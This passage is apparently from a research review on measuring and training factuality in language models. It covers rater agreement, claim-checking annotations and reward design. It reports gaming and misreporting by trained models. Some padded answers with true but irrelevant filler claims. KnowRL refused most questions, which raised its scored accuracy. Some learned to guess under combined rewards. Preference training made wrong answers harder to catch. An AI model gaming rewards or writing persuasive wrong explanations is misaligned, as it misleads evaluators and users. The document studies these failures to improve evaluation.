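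Three small language models rated the answers for the remaining results. Their judgments agreed with the students' at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is moderate agreement, although the paper calls it high. The models could reason before judging an answer without its explanation, but had to reply immediately when they saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose these settings because they matched the students best, but the score therefore reflects both the explanation and the lack of reasoning.

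### More accurate models and harder errors

More accurate models did not have more checkable explanations. On most of the tests they had lower balanced scores, and the difference came from their wrong answers. These are the results for four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Errors caught, if missed without the explanation | Errors caught, if also caught without the explanation |
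|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

The last column is especially worrying. When raters had rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers before seeing an explanation, they rejected it only 27.5% of the time after reading one.

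Better models don't necessarily write more deceptive explanations, because a stronger model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where raters would miss more of them anyway. The strongest models also made very few errors on the mathematics tests. DeepSeek-V3 got about 3 of the 200 MATH500 problems wrong, and those few answers determine half of its balanced score. Llama4-Maverick had the highest balanced score on that test (0.833) even though it was right 90% of the time, so an accurate model can also write explanations that raters can check.

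The researchers also followed two small models through training. Preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer raters prefer, made some wrong answers harder to catch. The Tulu model was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Before preference training, raters who saw its explanations caught 71.7% of the errors they missed without them. After preference training, this fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training made all the explanations more fluent, which removed clues that something was wrong. That would fit the tendency of human raters to miss errors in assertive answers.

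The full results are more mixed than this example suggests. The researchers tested two models on four sets of questions, and the balanced score rose after preference training in six of the eight cases. But in all eight, raters became worse on average at rejecting wrong answers and better at accepting right ones. Raters probably became more willing to accept any answer, much as the judges in the image experiment did. Preference training also made the models more accurate, though, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

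### Rewriting the style or adding doubt

The rewriting experiments are better evidence about explanations because they keep the answer the same. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite each explanation as numbered steps, in a formal and precise style, or in simpler language with the repetition removed. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the balanced score for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. On the other tests, the changes were small and inconsistent.

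They also tried to make an explanation's stated confidence match the model's internal confidence. They measured internal confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own words, the confidence rating it gave, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true. They then rewrote the explanations with the lowest internal confidence to sound uncertain, varying the share they rewrote from none to all.

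Hedging every explanation worked about as well as choosing which ones to hedge. The best share to hedge was usually close to none or all, and even then the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging only some explanations should have worked best if low confidence had been a good sign of error, but the models' confidence didn't identify their errors well enough for raters to learn much from the hedges.

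These are probably the paper's most important results for separating substance from manner. A clearer or more modest explanation can still contain the same mistake, and the reader has no more information for finding it. Hedges could still be informative if the model were better at recognising its own errors. The raters were models, though, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which better formatting helped people find errors.

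### Putting claim verdicts into the explanation

The method that did help on factual questions adds information from outside the explanation. It has three steps:

1. A small model, Tulu3.1-8B, lists the claims in the explanation, including its reasoning steps.
2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify.
3. The small model rewrites the explanation with a visible note beside each claim that is incorrect or can't be verified. The final answer stays the same.

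The balanced score rose for all three models on both factual tests:

| Model that wrote the answers | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.625 → 0.711 (+0.086) | 0.636 → 0.705 (+0.069) |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 0.657 → 0.723 (+0.066) | 0.685 → 0.723 (+0.038) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.640 → 0.685 (+0.045) | 0.670 → 0.696 (+0.026) |

The largest gain came mainly from wrong answers. For Llama's MMLU answers, raters caught 51% of the errors they had missed without an explanation, up from 29% with the original explanations. Some of that gain may come from the rewriting itself, because the three changes of style also raised Llama's MMLU score, by 0.029 to 0.043. The style changes had much less effect on the other two models.

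These are useful gains, but the scores are still far from 1, and the experiment has no human raters. It also doesn't show that splitting the explanation into claims was necessary. The list of claims could include the final answer, in which case raters would learn directly from the stronger model's note whether to accept it. Comparing the method with a single verdict from Claude on the whole answer would help settle this.

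The checker's instructions cover logical flaws as well as false statements, so it could object to the Neptune argument even though every statement in it is true. The objection would help someone who wanted to understand the subject, but it might also lead a rater to reject the right answer, which would lower the balanced score. The score measures whether raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, which isn't quite the same as whether the reasoning is good.

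A different method worked for mathematics. A model compared each answer with alternative answers to the same problem, then rewrote the explanation to point out the disagreements. This raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083 on the mathematics tests but had no consistent effect on factual questions. A calculation error may show up as a disagreement between attempts, whereas a model that has learned a false fact may well repeat it every time.

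### When the checker is wrong

Adding verdicts to an explanation also adds the checker's mistakes. Claude is given the question and the full explanation but no source documents, so its verdicts depend largely on what it learned in training. Even checkers with access to the evidence can disagree. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers judged the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

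In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see a checker's output. Their checker searched the web for evidence on sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether its output could still help people judge those sentences.

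Evidence alone helped the most overall. When raters saw the search results and selected quotations but no verdict, their accuracy on those sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 86% if the checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. If the checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, which largely cancelled out the gains.

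In a later round, once the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. These sentences were the hardest for the checker, so its verdicts would probably do less harm on an ordinary sample. A note that is usually right could still be worth showing, particularly to someone who knows little about the subject.

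Other studies suggest that people rely too much on such help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. Participants were less likely to notice errors when they read a model's explanation than when they read the article or a few relevant passages. But the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so this isn't a fair test of an independent checker. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that wrong verdicts from AI fact-checkers significantly influenced what people believed.

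It therefore seems sensible to show readers the evidence behind each verdict and leave them free to disagree. According to earlier research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professional fact-checkers want automated tools to identify the evidence for a verdict and anything that is uncertain or missing.

### Verdicts as part of an overall judgment

With an annotated explanation, a checker provides information about individual claims, and a rater decides whether to accept the answer. Because the rater sees the whole argument, they can recognize when a false claim doesn't affect the conclusion or when a set of true claims fails to support it. Adding a claim score to a judge's score, by contrast, applies a fixed formula whatever role each claim plays.

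Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a similar system for judge models that choose between two answers. It checks both answers with a version of SAFE that leaves out the relevance filter, then gives the results, the question and both answers to a model that picks the better answer. That model therefore also decides which facts matter.

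The researchers tested it on pairs of long factual answers, with errors deliberately added to one answer in each pair. With a simple judge based on GPT-4o, the share of correct choices rose from 63% to 81%. With a judge that had more detailed instructions and wrote its own answer for comparison, the share rose only from 78% to 80%. Better instructions therefore produced most of the improvement without fact-checking. The test also favours fact-checking, because the answers in each pair are meant to differ in factual accuracy.

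Results were mixed on mathematics, where the system ran code to check the working. On a set of hard school-level problems, the judge with detailed instructions did better without the extra checks. On questions outside the areas the tools were built for, agreement with the reference labels fell by up to about 2 points, partly because the system sometimes checked facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

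The final judge still sees the original wording, so a confident or warm tone could influence its choice. Jain and colleagues' best system limits this influence by accepting the checker's verdict when the checker is confident and otherwise using the majority vote of people who have seen the evidence. This was right for 91.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. But the system judges one sentence at a time, so it can't assess whether the sentences together form a good argument.

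## Training models on claim scores and an overall judgment

Evaluators use claim scores to grade a model's answers, but developers can also use the scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A measure that works for evaluation can fail as a training reward. A one-sentence biography can have 100% precision, but this does little harm when ranking ordinary models, because few of them answer that way. During training, though, a model tries many kinds of answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well. If the reward is precision alone, the easiest way to improve is to say less. Adding a reward for detail discourages that but encourages filler claims.

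Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

### A reward with three parts

Their solution was to combine the claim score with an overall judgment. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $S$ of them have support, its reward is

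$$\frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues counted the claims with a faster version of VeriScore. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six question sets. GPT-4o chose between each trained model's answers and the original model's.

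| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers GPT-4o preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
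| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result comes from the version with precision and relevance, which sets the weight on detail to zero. It raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The version with precision and detail scored best on the claim measures, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The researchers looked more closely and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant.

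These gains are large, but the training reward and the final scores both came from VeriScore, though with different models doing the checking. No people checked the results. The 54.4% also depends heavily on two of the six sets. On the other four, GPT-4o picked the trained model's answers 47% to 53% of the time, so it is safer to conclude that the answers didn't get worse overall than that they got better.

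### What filler claims are worth

Suppose an answer makes 15 claims and 10 are supported. The precision term divides the number of supported claims by the total plus one, which gives 10/16, or 0.63. If the model adds 10 true claims about something else, the term rises to 20/26, or 0.77.

That is a gain of 0.14, but with $\mu = 0.1$ the relevance term can subtract at most 0.1, so the padded answer gets a higher reward even if the padding is certain to lose the judge's preference. Usually that loss isn't certain. If padding lowered the chance of winning from 60% to 20%, $\mu$ would have to be at least 0.36 to cancel the gain.

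In general, adding $k$ true filler claims raises the precision term by

$$\frac{k\,(T+1-S)}{(T+1)(T+1+k)}$$

so the gain is larger when more of the original claims lack support. If all 15 claims had support, ten filler claims would add only 0.02. The temptation to pad is therefore strongest where the model knows least.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the precision term that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. If the model had stopped after admitting that it didn't know, it would have made no claims about the world and received at most 0.1.

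Even so, the relevance term seems to have helped in the original experiment, where it raised GPT-4o's preference from 43.5% to 54.4%. One possible reason is that training compares four answers to the same question, and these answers may differ by only a claim or two of filler. In the example with 15 claims, the first filler claim adds only 0.02, so adding it is a net loss if it lowers the chance of winning by more than about 22 percentage points. A small weight might therefore discourage gradual padding but be unable to stop a model that has already learned to pad heavily.

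A larger weight on the overall judgment would reward manner more, because the judge reads the whole answer. Replacing a false claim with a true one in a 15-claim answer adds 1/16, or about 0.06, to the score. At a weight of 0.1, winning over the judge is worth between one and two corrected errors. At 0.36, it is worth nearly six, and a warmer or more confident tone might be an easier way to gain that much than correcting errors.

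### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others that train models to be more factual. They first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could. They could not reproduce any method's results in full, although they did reproduce parts of several. FLAME made biographies more accurate, for example, but its answers won only 38% of helpfulness comparisons, against a published 51%.

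KnowRL shows how a reproducible gain can mislead. Its released model raised accuracy on a set of hard short questions from 2.00% to 5.71%, much as published, but this measure counts only the questions a model answered. The trained model refused 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2% for the original model, and got two of 500 right, down from nine.

KnowRL's correctness reward makes this unsurprising. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $3p - 1$ points on average, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Four of the researchers' own training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. In a fifth, which used the paper's preliminary training stage and learning rate, the model refused only 0.2% of the time, so the incentive doesn't always lead the model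 to refuse most questions.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and compared the results using one procedure. The table gives the results for 490 biographies. F1@K combines precision with whether an answer has enough supported claims, and claims irrelevant to the request get no credit in the last two columns.

| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@K, relevant claims only |
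|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average three words. The only other significant improvement is FactGRPO's rise of 0.017 in F1@K after the relevance filter. That rise is significant with $K$ set at 20 claims, but not at 23, the value when $K$ is recalculated with FactGRPO's answers included. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

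This reproduction is weak evidence against the published FactGRPO result. It ran for 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward barely rose during training. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that a run this short does not test the method itself. The comparison also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, trained once per method, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

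The study's charge of reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted, is also only partly convincing. Filler claims appeared in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies for each method that answered at length, and biographies with more of them earned a higher FactGRPO reward. But FactGRPO had the lowest share of biographies with filler, at 36%. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives about 1.1 filler claims per biography for FactGRPO, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On a second set of more varied requests, the figure rose slightly with training, from 4.0 to 4.4. So the reward favors filler, but this short training run didn't clearly teach the model to produce it. The original ablations, where GPT-4o's preference fell as the claim figures improved, are better evidence that longer training teaches models to add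 filler.

### The audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues also tested the measure itself and found that several scoring choices mattered more than the training method. Filtering out irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the more varied requests. Some of the other supported claims weren't worth counting either. VeriScore extracted bare song titles from one biography, and from another it extracted the same claim twice, that the subject was a community leader.

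Changing the evidence made a bigger difference. When the same verifier checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that answered at length, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking. Extraction was also unstable, with two runs on the same answers producing identical lists of claims less than half the time.

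Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both judged for support. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably makes models look less accurate than they are. If those rates held for every claim, the untrained model's precision on biographies would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the claims the two researchers disagreed on, and because the researchers deliberately included many irrelevant claims in the sample.

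The relevance filter has a similar weakness. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are an upper limit on the effect of filler.

These mistakes could do more damage in training than in evaluation. When a verifier rejects a true claim for lack of evidence, the model loses reward for making it, so it would presumably learn to favour facts that are easy to find on the web over more specific ones.

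### Combining scores during training

A better verifier would help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to pad. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), the verifier was exact, and the model was supposed to cite as few features as it needed to justify a decision. The first reward put more weight on citing enough features than on avoiding extra ones. Training raised the reward, but the average number of unnecessary features grew from 0.5 to 2.0. The researchers had to change the reward to penalize each extra feature.

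Relying on a judge alone doesn't solve the problem either. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately with three rewards. One was a judge's rating of overall quality, another was VeriScore, and the third gave 1 point if a verifier found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of incorrect claims in long answers, and the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares general chat answers.

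| Reward | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Training on the judge's rating made answers slightly less accurate. Training on VeriScore made them much more accurate but less useful, because the model learned to write irrelevant or trivially true statements. The all-or-nothing reward did well on both accuracy and usefulness. On biographies, it cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

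However, the all-or-nothing reward does not measure whether an answer is useful. Training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and when the researchers weakened that penalty, the model started writing short, uninformative answers. The good result therefore depends on the strength of that penalty.

An alternative is to add a claim score and an overall judgment together, as FactGRPO's reward does, but then a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that points for good behaviour are often easier to earn than points for being correct, so a model may give up correctness to earn them.

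Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining two rewards can make a model much worse at its task. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. When correctness was the only reward, one model solved 63% of the problems within four attempts. When they added the two rewards together, it learned to guess without working anything out, and solved 22%. Giving correctness 90% of the weight didn't help this model (21%). Neither did using the lower of the two scores (22%), because a long correct solution then earned nothing, while a short guess was rewarded whenever it was right. When they gave credit for brevity only if the answer was correct, the model solved 58% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than under the correctness reward alone.

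This suggests making the judge's rating count only if an answer passes its claim check. But a maths answer can't be correct without answering the question, whereas a chatbot's answer can pass a claim check by saying almost nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared rewards that handle this differently. Some of them used a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. These are the results for the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-4B:

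| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Full support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Full support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Checklist | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Full support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding only fully supported answers made the answers cover less, and rewarding only the checklist made them much less reliable. The combined reward in the last row adds the three parts with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and it improved both coverage and reliability over the untrained model. The third row adapts FactGRPO's reward, and its lower coverage suggests that a general reward for detail is a poor substitute for specifying which details matter. Wang and colleagues argue for adding the parts rather than strictly requiring full support,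 because an answer with one unsupported sentence should still get credit for what it covers. However, their main results don't include a reward that credits coverage only when every sentence has support.

Another reason to avoid a very strict requirement is that verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims. If the test allows no rejections, an entirely true answer with five claims passes 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), but one with 20 claims passes only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). The model would learn to write short answers even if all its claims were true.

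Padding can defeat a looser threshold if the threshold is set on precision, the share of claims that are supported. If an answer needs 80% precision to pass, one with 10 of 15 claims supported fails, but adding ten true filler claims brings it to 20 of 25 and it passes. A limit on the number of unsupported claims is harder to cheat this way, because the padded answer still has five. The model could meet that limit by deleting claims, so its answer should also have to meet a minimum level of completeness.

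The filler problem is easier to fix inside the claim score than with a larger weight on the judge. If only claims that are both supported and relevant count in the numerator, adding ten filler claims to the earlier example lowers the precision term from 0.63 to 0.38 (10/26). *Thomson* (2026), which describes training a research model, uses one list of extracted claims for both its factuality and relevance rewards. Judging relevance from such a list should also give tone less influence than asking a judge which answer it prefers. The main obstacle is that relevance labels can be unreliable, as the audit found, so some useful claims would lose credit.

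On this evidence, the overall judgment should probably be a small bonus for answers that already cover the main points and stay within a limit on unsupported claims. None of these experiments tests exactly that rule. So far, the best direct evidence is for adding a claim-support score to a score from a checklist written for each question, but it comes from two small models.

Training needs a single number, but developers can still report its parts separately. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing relevance-aware scores together with claim counts and refusal rates. Those figures would have revealed FAITH's three-word biographies and KnowRL's refusals. It would also help to score the trained model with a verifier and a knowledge source not used in its training. If the model has only learned what one verifier accepts, its score should improve less under another.
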